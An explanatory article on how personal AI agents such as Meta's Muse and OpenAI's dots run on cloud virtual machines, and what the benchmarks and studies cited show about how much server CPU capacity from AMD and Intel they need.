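# Personal AI agents and the demand for AMD and Intel server CPUs

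## What is a personal AI agent, and why does it need a CPU?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to choose the next one. A personal agent does errands and office tasks for one user and keeps working when the user is away. Meta released one, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). Dots schedule meetings, arrange travel, draw up budgets and write code, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In both products, each user's agent has its own computer in the cloud.

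From September into October, investors and the press credited such agents with raising demand for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that AMD and Intel make. On the day dots came out, CFi.CN's *Muse引爆个人Agent革命 CPU需求进入爆发拐点* (2026) relayed brokerage research that named both chipmakers among the companies that would gain from Muse. By 9 October, analysts were writing that Muse and dots were pushing the market towards one always-on cloud computer per person, according to a summary of their research in CFi.CN's *AI智能体引爆CPU需求 CPU成算力新核心* (2026).

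Agents use CPUs, for reasons the rest of this section explains. It is much harder to establish whether Muse and dots have caused a rise in CPU sales. In the spring of 2026, before Muse existed, executives at Intel and AMD were already linking CPU demand to agents and to inference (running a trained AI model to produce output), as Tom's Hardware's *CPUs are cool again* reported.

Muse is the agent, and Muse Spark is the AI model that powers it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse Spark as the company's most capable model at the time.

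### The processors and the machines

A CPU, or central processing unit, runs operating systems, browsers and ordinary programs. It contains cores, each of which works through its own instructions, and a server CPU can have hundreds of them. A core is good at work with many conditions, such as logging in if a page requires it or choosing another date if the first is taken. Huxiu's *为什么 CPU 重新变得重要？* (2026), a Chinese article on why CPUs matter again, compares a CPU to an office where the cores are the desks and the speed of each core is how fast the person at the desk works.

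A thread is one stream of instructions. Many server cores run two threads at once, so that while one is waiting for data from memory, the other can use the core's circuits. The largest of AMD's newest server chips has 256 cores and so runs 512 threads. Some competing chips run only one thread per core, so core counts alone are a poor way to compare chips.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of much simpler cores that apply the same operation to a great many numbers at the same moment. Running a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers in bulk, so the GPU suits it. The two kinds of chip are bad at each other's work. As Red Hat, a software company, explains, a GPU that had to run an ordinary Python program would leave most of its capacity idle, while a CPU can do a large model's arithmetic correctly but takes far longer over it. Red Hat sells software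 for running models on both, and has an interest in CPUs looking useful, but no one in the field disputes this division of labour. (Small models do run acceptably on CPUs alone.)

Every CPU belongs to a family that shares a set of basic instructions. The two main families in servers are x86 and Arm. Intel originated x86, and AMD makes x86 chips under a cross-licence, as FactSet (2026) notes. AMD's line of x86 server CPUs is called EPYC, and Intel's is called Xeon. Amazon's Graviton and Nvidia's Grace and Vera are Arm CPUs. Linux and the common browsers run on both families, so an agent's errand doesn't require a chip from AMD or Intel. AMD and Intel presumably come up first because they together dominate the market for server CPUs, as RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported in February 2026.

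A cloud company runs software that divides one physical server into many virtual machines (VMs), so that many users can share it. Each VM behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system, memory and storage, and is isolated from the others. The company measures a VM's share of the processor in vCPUs, and one vCPU is often one thread. At that ratio, a chip with 512 threads provides 512 vCPUs, or more if the company oversubscribes the chip by assigning the same thread to several VMs, expecting that few will be busy at once.

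A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent runs code, so that a bug or a malicious web page can't do harm outside it. Some sandboxes last for a single task. Huxiu gives the example of Claude Tag, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, whose system creates a sandbox when a task arrives and removes it when the task is done. Personal agents have mostly moved towards a lasting cloud computer instead, where files stay in their folders and the user's accounts stay logged in. Huxiu describes an agent planning a trip, which researches destinations one day, hears back from a hotel the next and changes the plan on the third when a flight is rescheduled. If its machine were removed between these steps, the agent would have to start again each time.

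### One errand, step by step

When someone asks about restaurants in a chatbot that only answers questions, a CPU in the server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts it in a queue, according to Red Hat. The GPU then runs the model to produce the answer one token at a time, with a brief exchange with the CPU after each, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The CPU sends the answer back, and the session ends after that single round trip. The GPU does nearly all of the computation.

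Suppose the user asks a personal agent to book a table for four on Friday evening. The model can only produce text, so to open a web page, it outputs a request to use a tool. A program on the agent's own machine reads the request and carries it out. This step is called a tool call, and the errand alternates between tool calls and runs of the model. In the table below, "CPU" means the processor of the agent's own machine.

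| Step | What happens | At work | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent's program collects the user's message, its notes on the user's tastes and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model | CPU | GPU |
| 2 | The model reads all this and picks an action: open a booking site and search for Friday at 19:30 | GPU | CPU |
| 3 | The browser loads the site, runs the page's scripts, lays the page out and enters the search | CPU | GPU |
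| 4 | The model reads the resulting page, finds nothing free at 19:30 and picks 20:15 | GPU | CPU |
| 5 | The browser selects 20:15 and fills in the form | CPU | GPU |
| 6 | The model reads the completed form and decides to ask the user for approval | GPU | CPU |
| 7 | The user is in a meeting and answers twenty minutes later | Neither | Both |
| 8 | The browser submits the form and loads the confirmation page | CPU | GPU |
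| 9 | The model reads the confirmation and writes a message to the user | GPU | CPU |

This is a short errand that goes well. According to Huxiu, an agent usually goes through the loop dozens of times, sometimes hundreds. An agent can also split a job among several sub-agents that run at the same time, which multiplies the work on the CPU. Some errands fail for reasons unrelated to processors. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

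"Waiting" in the table refers only to this errand. While the browser loads a page, the company that operates the GPU can use it for other users' requests. Similarly, the cloud company can lend an idle thread to another VM. The user still has to wait, because neither half of the loop can start until the other has finished. Analysts whose research CFi.CN relayed on 29 September emphasized this delay, arguing that the CPU's capacity directly limits how fast a task gets done, so a faster model or GPU is not enough.

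That is true for some tasks but overstated for others. During step 3, the CPU is idle part of the time while it waits for the booking site to respond. Huxiu also says a faster CPU may make no noticeable difference when a job mostly waits for the network or for files. Compiling a large program, by contrast, keeps the cores busy throughout. How the time divides between CPU and GPU therefore depends heavily on the task.

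### Host CPUs and agent-side CPUs

The table leaves out the host CPU, which sits in the same server as the GPU. Whenever the GPU is working, the host CPU prepares its data, schedules requests and moves results in and out. It does the same job for an agent as for a chatbot. The CPU that runs the browser in steps 3, 5 and 8 is an agent-side CPU. It can be in a different server from the GPUs, or in a different building, because only text and perhaps a picture of the screen pass between the agent's machine and the model.

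In slides from July 2026, AMD (2026) treats host CPUs and the servers that hold agents' sandboxes as separate markets with different requirements. Host CPUs need high-frequency cores and fast connections to other components, since a slow host leaves an expensive GPU idle, while sandbox servers need as many capable cores per watt as possible. AMD also counts ordinary servers for web pages, databases and storage as part of what agents require. This is somewhat reasonable, since the restaurant's booking site also runs on a server and the agent's visits add to its load, but AMD sells chips for all of these machines and benefits from a broad definition.

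A host CPU could in principle run the browser too. But Huxiu argues that this would take up time the host needs to keep the GPU supplied, so once there is enough of this work, it makes sense to run it on separate racks of CPUs.

The claim about Muse and dots mainly concerns these agent-side CPUs. Each GPU server design includes a set number of host CPUs, so host CPU sales follow GPU sales. The number of agent-side CPUs needed depends instead on how many agents there are and how busy they keep their machines. If personal agents become common, a company could need many more CPUs without buying proportionally more GPUs. This possibility interested investors in AMD and Intel.

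### An answer in seconds and a job that lasts for days

A chatbot stops working once it has answered. Meta says Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, draws the same contrast between ChatGPT, which people opened when they wanted an answer, and an OpenAI agent that keeps working in the background. On 2 December 2026, when dots reached the cheaper Plus subscription worldwide, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* listed several uses for them, including watching several websites for a flat that fits the user's budget, a job with no natural end. Riley reports that dots also do some work nobody has requested, looking through the user's connected apps for ways to help when they have no task.

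Agents had their own computers before both products. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* described an agent that worked through tasks on "its own computer". Many other agents used the computer the user already had. According to Huxiu, the growth in agents during the first half of 2026 came mainly from coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running on people's laptops. The laptop's CPU handled the tool calls, so nobody had to buy a server for that part of the work. When the agent moves to the cloud, the same browser and programs run on a server CPU that Meta, OpenAI or a cloud supplier has to provide. This move alone can raise demand for server CPUs, even if people give their agents no more work than before. They may well give them more, since a cloud agent keeps running when the user shuts the laptop.

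But a job that lasts for days can use only minutes of processor time. Suppose no table is free on Friday, and the user tells the agent to watch for a cancellation. If the agent checks the booking page every ten minutes, and each check takes five seconds of processor time (both figures are illustrative), three days of watching use 36 minutes of one thread's time. The VM's files take up storage for all 72 hours, and if the VM stays on, it holds its memory throughout as well.

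## What computers do Muse and OpenAI's dots run on?

Muse and dots run on Linux virtual machines in the cloud. Meta has described much of the software on its machines but did not name the processor in its launch post. Public knowledge of the chips comes from people who ran commands and a benchmark inside the machines. They found that both products run on AMD EPYC chips, with two cores for a Muse agent and nine for a dot.

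### Muse's Secure VM

Meta calls the machine Muse Secure VM. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), published on launch day, describes in detail how the agent works so that users can judge how far to trust it. Sheasha is a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI unit.

The VM holds the authoritative copy of everything a user puts into Muse, according to *What is Meta Muse?* (2026) by eesel, a firm that sells AI agents to businesses. Data leaves the VM only for inference and telemetry (technical reports on how the system is running). So Muse Spark runs on other computers, and the VM's processor does only the agent-side work.

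According to Vellum, which sells a competing personal agent, the VM has a Chromium browser, local storage and enough processing capacity to compile code and run several sub-agents at once. It also runs cron jobs, which are programs that Linux starts at set times. For example, a cron job can start a flight price check at six every morning, even if the user's phone is off. The Muse app only exchanges messages with the VM, so closing the app doesn't interrupt anything running there.

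Vellum adds that the browsing sub-agent works from the page's accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's text, buttons and fields that browsers normally produce for screen readers. Using the tree gives the model much less to read than the page's full code. It probably saves little CPU work, because the browser still has to load the page and run its scripts to produce the list.

The VM keeps the user's data and the credentials for connected services between tasks. Muse can use a password without having access to it, because the agent handles only stand-in tokens and the real credentials are stored in a separate compartment of the same machine.

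A second agent, Sentinel, also runs on the VM and checks everything that Muse tries to send out. Muse can only propose sending an email, for example. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel then looks for an existing policy that covers the action and, if there is none, asks the user. Muse pauses until the user answers. According to eesel, the approval request appears in the app outside the chat, so a malicious web page that has taken control of Muse can't fake the user's consent in conversation.

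Muse works inside a container, a walled-off part of a Linux system with its own files and restricted rights. Sentinel and the stored credentials are outside the container, so someone who takes over the agent can't switch off the checks. A VM with two cores has to run the agent's program, a browser, any sub-agents and Sentinel, which inspects all outgoing traffic. Sentinel's share of that work may well be small, but Meta didn't publish a measurement of it in its launch post.

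The isolation protects users from each other's agents and from attackers, but not from Meta. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, a vice-president at Superintelligence Labs, told *Wired* that Meta could technically look inside the machines, although its policies forbid it. Meta planned to offer a Muse Confidential VM later in 2026, which would run in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that encrypts a VM's memory so that even the company operating the server can't read it. The user would hold the key. Recent server CPUs from both AMD and Intel have such a feature, so the plan doesn't favour either company.

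At launch, Muse was available only in the United States. People can use it in an iPhone or Android app, on the web or in WhatsApp, and Meta has said that support for its AI glasses will follow. SiliconANGLE reports a free allowance of up to 100 million tokens a week. This limits how much the model reads and writes, but it is little guide to how long the VM may run or how hard its processor may work.

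### The machines behind dots

Dots had two predecessors. OpenAI released the first, Operator, in January 2025, and it used a browser in the cloud to fill in forms and place orders. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, could also connect to services such as Gmail and GitHub, as VentureBeat reported at the time. Users access dots through ChatGPT, and the Plus plan has included them since December.

At launch, dots ran on the model GPT-6 Astra, according to *Az OpenAI dot ágense AMD EPYC processzorokon fut* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art at using computers and browsing, the skills an agent with its own machine needs most.

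HardverFokusz.hu reports that each VM comes with Chromium and a terminal, where a user or an agent types commands. Dots can also use more than 4,000 plug-ins to connect to applications such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. A plug-in usually takes less processor time than the browser. For example, a dot can get the text of a Slack message directly through a plug-in, whereas the browser would have to load the whole Slack site and run its scripts first. Two dots with identical machines could therefore use very different amounts of processor time, depending on whether their users' services have plug-ins.

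### What people found inside

Muse can run terminal commands, including the standard Linux ones that list a machine's processor and memory. Roach (2026) reported the results on 25 September in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores*. Downing (2026) covered dots in *Geekbench 7 results suggest OpenAI’s dots agent runs on nine-core AMD EPYC*, published on 30 September, the day after their launch. Geekbench is a benchmark program that times a processor on a fixed set of tasks. It gives one score for a single core and another for all the cores together, with higher scores for faster processors.

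| | Muse | dots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip in the server | AMD EPYC 9D25 | AMD EPYC 9V74 |
| Cores on the whole chip | 128 | 80 |
| Cores that the VM reports | 2 | 9 |
| Memory that the VM reports | 8 GB | 9.73 GB |
| Geekbench 7 multi-core score | About a sixth of dots' | 9,435 |

A dot's machine also has 32 GB of storage and scored 1,667 on a single core, according to MPAK's (2026) article *Для каждого ИИ-агента OpenAI dots выделена виртуальная машина с девятью ядрами CPU* on the Russian site iXBT. MPAK notes that the chip is not the newest. It is from AMD's Zen 4 generation, one generation older than the Muse chip, which is from Turin.

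A dot's machine has four and a half times as many cores as a Muse agent's but only about a fifth more memory. OpenAI may expect dots to do heavier work, such as compiling code, or it may let them use more of the server when other machines are idle.

There is less evidence about dots than the number of articles suggests. HardverFokusz.hu, MPAK and Downing all give the same score of 9,435, which MPAK took from another news site, Wccftech, so the outlets are repeating one measurement. Somebody uploaded it four days before dots came out, so the machine may have been a test version that OpenAI later changed. Downing does refer to the "newest runs" when comparing dots with Muse, so there was more than one result. Downing and MPAK hedge with "suggest" and "apparently", while HardverFokusz.hu states the specifications as fact.

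The operating systems are also somewhat uncertain. HardverFokusz.hu reports that dots run on Ubuntu 24.04.3 or Debian, which are two versions of Linux. People may have looked at two kinds of machine, or there may be a Debian container inside an Ubuntu machine. Muse seems to be set up the second way, since Roach reports an Ubuntu host and Vellum reports a Debian container.

### Is a "core" a core?

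A program inside a VM can detect only the processor that the virtualization software presents. That software can present a thread as a full core, and Geekbench then counts it as a core. HardverFokusz.hu describes the Muse machine as having two vCPUs, which could be two threads rather than two cores. Without oversubscription, a chip with 128 cores and 256 threads has room for 64 Muse agents if each gets two physical cores. If each gets two threads, it has room for 128, so the same number of agents would need half as many chips.

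The Muse agent probably doesn't have two full cores to itself. If the newest dots runs scored close to 9,435 on the benchmark, Muse scored a sixth of that, or about 1,570, for both of its cores together. One core of a dot scored 1,667 on an older Zen 4 chip, and two full Turin cores should beat that comfortably. Muse may have the two threads of one core. Meta may also cap the processor time that each VM gets, or other VMs on the server may have been busy during the test.

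Dots' benchmark scores are consistent with either nine physical cores or nine threads, so we can't tell which they have by the same reasoning. Their multi-core score is 5.7 times their single-core score. Nine physical cores would ideally give nine times, but benchmarks seldom reach that because cores share memory and wait for each other. Nine threads would occupy four and a half cores. If the second thread on a core adds about a quarter to its output, which is a reasonable rule of thumb, the result would be about 5.6 times.

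Even a reliable count of cores wouldn't show how much processor time Meta or OpenAI sets aside for each agent. A company that oversubscribes its servers can show nine cores to every VM. A benchmark that lasts only minutes could miss this if the server's other VMs were mostly idle at the time. Repeating the benchmark at different hours would help, as would checking Linux's figure for "steal time", the share of time when a VM had work to do but the server was using the processor for something else. A rise in steal time in the evening would be good evidence of oversubscription.

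These machines also may not be typical. Vellum writes that paid Muse plans include more computing capacity and storage, so subscribers may have larger VMs than the one Roach describes. A day after the launch, eesel noted that Meta had not published the details of its paid tiers. Large cloud operators usually run several generations of server at once, and users can't choose which one hosts their VM.

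Both of the chips that people have identified are AMD's, but so few sightings can't rule out Intel or Arm machines. If a fifth of Muse agents ran on Intel chips and the rest on AMD, the chance that five users picked at random would all find AMD is 0.8^5, or about one in three. The sightings do show that AMD chips run at least some of these agents, which no one has shown for Intel.

MPAK reports that dots run on OpenAI's own servers, but a benchmark can't confirm this because the processor's name is the same whether OpenAI owns the server or rents it from a cloud company.

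### Lasting computers and temporary sandboxes

Muse and dots give an agent a persistent workspace. NVIDIA has a similar design for businesses, called Secure Agent Workspace. NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* describes agents that read code, run tests and draft updates for hours at a time on behalf of one employee. The employee connects from a laptop or another device, but the agent runs in a workspace that the company manages.

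Claude Tag's sandboxes, by contrast, last for a single task. Microsoft's Hyperlight takes short-lived sandboxes further, with very small virtual machines that start in a few tens of milliseconds. They start quickly because they leave out the operating system and the virtual devices, such as a simulated disk, that a normal virtual machine has. Without an operating system, programs have to be written for Hyperlight, so an ordinary browser wouldn't run there. Hyperlight therefore suits an agent that needs to run one short function safely, but not one that needs a browser to book a restaurant.

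Temporary sandboxes are also common in training. An AI model that is learning to act as an agent attempts the same task many times, and each attempt has to begin in a clean environment because leftovers from the previous one would spoil it. *Scaling Agentic RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes how Tencent, the Chinese technology company, runs such sandboxes on a very large scale. gVisor is open-source software that puts a protective layer between a program and the server's operating system. These sandboxes also use CPUs, but the number Tencent needs for them depends on how much training it does, not on users' errands.

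The kind of machine depends on whether it and its files remain after the task ends, not on which tools it has. According to Vellum, Manus, another cloud agent, works in a sandbox with a browser, a terminal and a file system. Muse's machine has all three as well.

A lasting computer holds resources, most noticeably memory, for longer because it exists between tasks. The agent from the previous section checks a booking page every ten minutes for three days, or 432 times. If each check ran in a fresh 8 GB sandbox that existed for 15 seconds, including startup, the sandboxes would exist for 1.8 hours in total and use 14.4 gigabyte-hours of memory (gigabytes multiplied by hours). An 8 GB VM that stayed on for all 72 hours would use 576 gigabyte-hours, or 40 times as much. The checks take about the same processor time either way, though the fresh sandboxes may need more because each has to start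 a browser and log in to the booking site again.

The server can reassign an idle core to another VM in a fraction of a second, but memory is harder to share. A browser keeps its open pages in memory even when nobody is using them, and the server can't give that space to another VM without first saving the contents somewhere. Idle agents can therefore fill a server's memory long before its processor is busy.

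A company can avoid much of this by suspending idle machines. It copies the VM's memory to storage, frees the memory and cores for others, and restores everything when a message arrives or a scheduled job is due. To the user, the computer seems always on, apart from a short delay. For example, restoring 8 GB at 2 GB a second takes four seconds. That delay hardly matters for a job that runs once a day, but it matters more for an agent that wakes every ten minutes, and most for one that has to react at once to an incoming email. Meta promises a "dedicated" computer in its launch post, but it could keep that promise and still suspend the machine for most of the day.

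## How much of an agent's work falls on the CPU?

Tool calls can take less than 5% of an agent's running time or more than 80%, depending on the task. The best evidence on agents that resemble Muse comes from *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that tool calls took 13–48% of the time and that the CPU in the agent's machine was idle for more than 80% of the run. A more commonly cited figure, 50–90%, comes from a study of five workloads, and its upper end is for searching a very large collection of documents.

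### Elapsed time and processor time

Suppose an errand takes 60 seconds of inference and 40 seconds of tool calls, with no overlap. Tool calls then take 40% of the elapsed time. But if the browser spends 30 of those 40 seconds waiting for websites and keeps one thread busy for the other 10, the errand uses an average of only 10% of one thread over the full 100 seconds.

The number of CPUs a company has to buy depends on its agents' total processor time and how much of it is used at once. If 1,000 of these errands ran at the same time, they would keep about 100 threads busy on average, and the company would want some spare threads for peaks. Mistaking the 40% for CPU work would lead to an estimate of 400 threads.

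A tool call's share of a task's running time can also understate how much it uses the CPU. A tool call that compiles a program on eight threads for 10 seconds takes only 10% of a 100-second task, but it uses 80 seconds of processor time.

### Where "50 to 90%" comes from

AMD states in a brochure for business customers, *CPU demand is exploding thanks largely to agentic AI*, that tool processing and orchestration on the CPU account for 50–90% of agentic AI's running time. Orchestration is the work of the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. In Fierce Network's *Akamai warns of an agentic AI 'latency crisis'*, the cloud company Akamai put CPU-side processing at up to 90.6% of the total.

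AMD's footnote cites *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025), in which 90.6% is the highest result. Krishna is at the Georgia Institute of Technology, but Wang works at Intel and Raj did the work during an internship there, so AMD's marketing uses evidence that its main competitor helped produce.

For the 2025 version, Raj and colleagues timed five workloads on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU.

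| Workload | What it does | Tool | Time spent on the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haystack | Answers questions from a collection of documents | Document search | 6.0–8.0 seconds, or 84.5–90.6% of the total |
| LangChain | Answers questions from the web | Web search and a summarizing program | Up to 4.2 seconds for search and 3.5 for summaries |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Solves programming problems | Running commands and code | 43.8–78.7% of the total |
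| ChemCrow | Answers chemistry questions | Finding and reading papers | 4.0–10.1 seconds, in runs of 12.6–18.8 seconds |
| Toolformer | Solves maths problems | WolframAlpha, an online calculator | 1.4–1.7 seconds |

Haystack's search compared each question with every document in a 305 GB collection. The model then answered in half a second or less. Raj and colleagues chose this exhaustive search because an earlier study had found that it led to more accurate answers than approximate search, which checks only part of the collection and is much faster. A personal agent looking for a restaurant would normally send its query to a search engine, whose servers would do the searching.

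Haystack and LangChain also follow a fixed order of steps that a programmer wrote, so they aren't agents in the usual sense. In the other three workloads the model chooses what to do next, but only the coding agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, ran its tools mainly on the server's own CPU. Toolformer sent its calculations to WolframAlpha's computers, and ChemCrow had to wait for online archives to send it papers. Raj and colleagues left both out of their later tests of CPU scheduling because they depend heavily on outside services.

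The 50% figure is harder to trace because AMD doesn't explain it. It is too high as a lower limit, even for the 2025 results. The coding agent spent 43.8% of its time running code on one benchmark, and ChemCrow's shortest search took 4.0 seconds of a run that lasted at least 12.6 seconds, or at most 32%.

Raj and colleagues have since revised the study, with results from two main systems that have different GPUs. One combines Nvidia's Grace CPU with an H200 GPU. They now use a smaller document collection (115 GB), and retrieval takes 81–83% of the total time. For Toolformer, the model itself takes about 88%, which leaves about 12% for everything else. A fair summary of the five workloads is therefore "about 12 to 83%", which is too wide to be much use in estimating CPU demand.

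### Coding agents in everyday use

Tool calls take much less time in ordinary coding work. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from the first week of June 2026. The model accounted for 85.4% of the time and tools for 4.7%. These shares must exclude time spent waiting for the user, because those waits took up a median of 80.1% of the session when there was more than one message. Most of the authors work at Microsoft.

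There are several reasons why the tools' share is so small:

- **Short tool calls.** In one session that Liu and colleagues show in detail, opening a file took 76 milliseconds, while the model calls before and after it took 9.1 and 4.0 seconds.
- **Long prompts.** The model received a median of 68,000 tokens at each call, although it could reuse its earlier processing for most of them.
- **Few heavy commands.** Only 8.1% of user requests led mainly to work in the terminal. Another 30.5% led mainly to reading code, and 20.2% involved no tools at all.
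- **Overlap.** Most tools ran while a model call was also in progress, so they added little to the total time.

The study also covers only software that runs inside two code editors, Visual Studio and VS Code. Many of these tool calls would have run on the developer's own computer, so the study shows how coding agents spend their time but doesn't measure how many server CPUs they use.

*Agentic AI Demands More Than GPUs* (Nenni, 2026), an article on the semiconductor site SemiWiki, describes an experiment with a very different result. A GPU generated solutions to programming tasks, and CPUs ran and checked them in sandboxes. Across more than 2,000 tasks, the sandboxes took slightly longer than the GPU, even though the system had many cores. Nenni doesn't say who ran the experiment or paid for it. SemiWiki lists the article under Intel Foundry, Intel's chip manufacturing business, with an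 Intel banner at the top, so Intel may have been involved.

The two results are compatible because every task in the sandbox experiment ended with running code, while most Copilot requests involve a lot of reading and little or no execution. Nenni's article also describes a workflow that looks for anomalies in financial filings, in which adding information from web searches took much longer than running the model. Much of that time was presumably spent waiting for websites. Nenni nevertheless recommends a CPU-to-GPU ratio, which should depend on processor time rather than elapsed time.

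### The agents closest to Muse

Park and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes, two popular open-source agents, along with OpenHands, which is mainly for coding. OpenClaw's developers describe it as a personal AI assistant, so it is the closest of the three to Muse. The team included researchers from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the Chinese company Ant Group. Singapore's Ministry of Education and Ant Group funded the work.

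The study used 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks, which cover programming, terminal work and writing research reports, and ran each task five times. Tool calls took between 13% and 48% of the total time, with the highest share for Hermes on the terminal tasks. Orchestration took as much as another 9%. A few tool calls took thousands of times longer than others, so the average is a poor predictor of how long any particular call will take.

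These shares depend on how fast the model responds. Park and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. Muse and dots probably use much larger models. If those models take longer to respond, tool calls will take a smaller share of the time, even if the agent's machine does the same work.

None of the three benchmarks involves booking a table or filling in a travel form. The research tasks come closest because the agent has to find and read web pages. Their tools used so little CPU that Park and colleagues left them out of a cost comparison. But research tools often fetch only a page's text, which takes less computation than loading the page in Muse's Chromium browser. A good test of the claim about Muse and dots would measure CPU time while an agent completed ordinary errands in a full browser.

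### How busy is the CPU during a tool call?

LangChain's web workload fetches pages, which is mostly waiting, and then runs a program that picks out their most important sentences, which is computing. When Raj and colleagues ran many copies at once, fetching took hardly any longer, because a core can work on one copy while another waits for a website. Summarizing took 2.9 seconds on average with 64 copies but 6.3 seconds with 128, because the server had only 96 threads. Timing a single copy could make the two steps look about equally demanding on the CPU.

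Park and colleagues recorded the CPU use of OpenClaw and Hermes every second. The CPU was idle more than 80% of the time overall, but less than 20% of the time during tool calls. A CPU with one busy core and several idle ones still counts as active, so tool calls didn't necessarily use over 80% of the processor's capacity. But the terminal and programming tasks clearly involved real computation, in short bursts.

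The paper also includes data from about 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform, each running an agent similar to OpenClaw, over an eight-hour working day. CPU use was spiky here too. The paper gives only relative values, to protect the platform's data, so we can't tell how many cores the agents used. The platform also recorded use as one-minute averages, which hide bursts of a few seconds.

Changing the processor's speed is another way to separate computing from waiting. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this at Brown University in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*. They recorded a model's responses on 39 terminal tasks, then replayed them on an Intel desktop CPU at different settings, so the agent received identical instructions in each run. They subtracted the model's time, which left the time on the CPU side, including any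 waiting.

Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz gave each core 2.2 times as many cycles per second. If the CPU had been computing the whole time, the average task would have gone from 28.0 seconds to 12.7. It actually went to 23.2. The measurements fit a simple formula:

time = W / f + R

Here f is the clock speed, W is the number of cycles of computation, and R is the time that doesn't depend on the clock. The results at 2.5 and 5.5 GHz give a W of about 22 billion cycles and an R of 19.2 seconds. The formula predicts 24.1 seconds at 4.5 GHz, which matches what Adiletta and colleagues measured. Computation that a faster clock could speed up made up about 31% of the time on the CPU side at 2.5 GHz and 17% at 5.5 GHz.

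The remaining 19 seconds probably consist of downloads, disk access and pauses built into programs. Slow memory seems to explain little of that time, because running the parts of the chip that connect the cores to memory at 4 GHz instead of 1 GHz saved only about a second. For a single agent, going from one core to four also saved only about a second, and going from four to eight made no clear difference.

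A faster clock helped more when eight agents ran at once, and the median task finished 1.34 times as fast. Agents that share a processor sometimes wait for each other's computation, and a faster clock shortens that wait too.

Energy use also suggests that tool time is not the same as CPU work. In their revised study, Raj and colleagues measured how much energy each chip used above its idle level. The CPU accounted for 61% of this energy in document retrieval, but only 10–16% in the coding agent when up to eight tasks ran at once, even though running code had taken 44–79% of the coding agent's time in the 2025 version. This is weaker evidence than the clock-speed test, because a busy GPU generally draws much more power than a few busy CPU cores. The CPU's share rose to 33% with 128 coding tasks, when many more cores had work to do.

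### How many cores does an agent need?

An agent may need more than a tiny fraction of a core even if its average use is low, because the user has to wait while a tool call uses the processor. *Beyond Energy* (2026), a study of the environmental costs of running language models, gave each agent in its experiments 1.5 logical cores, or threads, and 12 GB of memory, based on the agents' observed use. That is fairly close to Muse's machine, with two reported cores and 8 GB, and far below the nine cores of a dot.

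Some work slows down sharply when it has too few cores. Adiletta and colleagues describe an experiment by Choi and others on a cloud machine with an AMD EPYC chip. For one set of questions, raising the allocation from two cores to eight cut the delay by a factor of 13. Four times as many cores can do at most about four times as much computing, so most of the improvement probably came from shorter queues. With two cores, requests arrived faster than the machine could handle them.

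Agents can also slow each other down even when there are enough cores for all of them. In a test by Chang and others, eight sandboxes for the coding agent Codex ran 1.22 times slower when they shared 128 cores than when the same number of cores was divided evenly, with 16 reserved for each sandbox. Chang and others couldn't identify which part of the hardware was responsible.

Intel makes a similar point about queues in Eibschitz Segal's *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, which cites an analysis of 739 conversations with Claude Code. CPU processing and waiting together made up less than 1% of the total delay with one request and as much as 15% with 32 simultaneous requests, mostly because requests had to queue. The analysis seems to time requests to the model, so it concerns host CPUs rather than the CPUs of the agents' own machines. Part of what people call "CPU time" is therefore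 time spent waiting for a CPU. More cores or better scheduling would shorten that wait without changing the amount of computation.

### Why faster GPUs make CPUs matter more

The errand in the earlier example takes 60 seconds of inference and 40 seconds of tool calls. If the GPU becomes twice as fast, inference takes 30 seconds and the errand takes 70. The tool calls' share of the total rises from 40% to 57%, although they take no longer than before. Doubling the GPU's speed again saves only 15 more seconds, and even an infinitely fast GPU would leave the user waiting 40 seconds.

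Speeding up the tools therefore matters more. Halving their time saves 20 seconds in either case, which is 20% of a 100-second errand but 29% of a 70-second one. Raj and colleagues found that, of their two systems, the one with the faster GPU spent a larger share of its time on tool calls.

A faster CPU saves this much time only if the tools spend all 40 seconds computing. If the browser spends 30 of those seconds waiting for websites, a CPU that is twice as fast saves five seconds, and the errand takes 65 seconds instead of 70.

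Faster GPUs also increase the number of CPUs a company needs for each GPU. A GPU that handles one request at a time and always has another waiting might do the inference for 60 errands an hour, with tool calls that take 40 minutes in total. If the GPU were twice as fast, it could serve 120 errands an hour, with 80 minutes of tool calls, so it would need twice as much agent-side CPU capacity.

But the company won't necessarily buy more CPUs. If its users still want only 60 errands an hour, it can serve them with half as much GPU time and the same number of CPUs as before. It will buy more CPUs if people give their agents more to do, perhaps because the agents have become faster or cheaper, or if it keeps all its GPUs and finds more work for them.

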